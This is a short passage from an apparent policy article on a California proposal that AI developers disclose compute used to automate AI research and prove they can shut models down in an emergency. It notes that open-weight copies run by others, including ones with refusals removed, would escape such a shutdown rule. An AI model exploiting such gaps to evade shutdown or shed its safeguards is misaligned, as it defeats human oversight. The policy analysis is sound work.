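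Compute would still have some uses under the plan. In a CalMatters article reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost (2026), Johnson lists a proposal that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. Another would make developers of large AI systems prove that they can shut their models down in an emergency. The state would need to define "large", and training compute is the obvious candidate.

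The shutdown requirement could affect open-weight models more than any other part of the plan. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but not the copies on other people's computers. If legislators require a developer to be able to stop every copy, no company under the law could publish a large model's weights. If they require it to stop only the copies it runs itself, the requirement would not cover a copy that someone else runs with its refusals removed.
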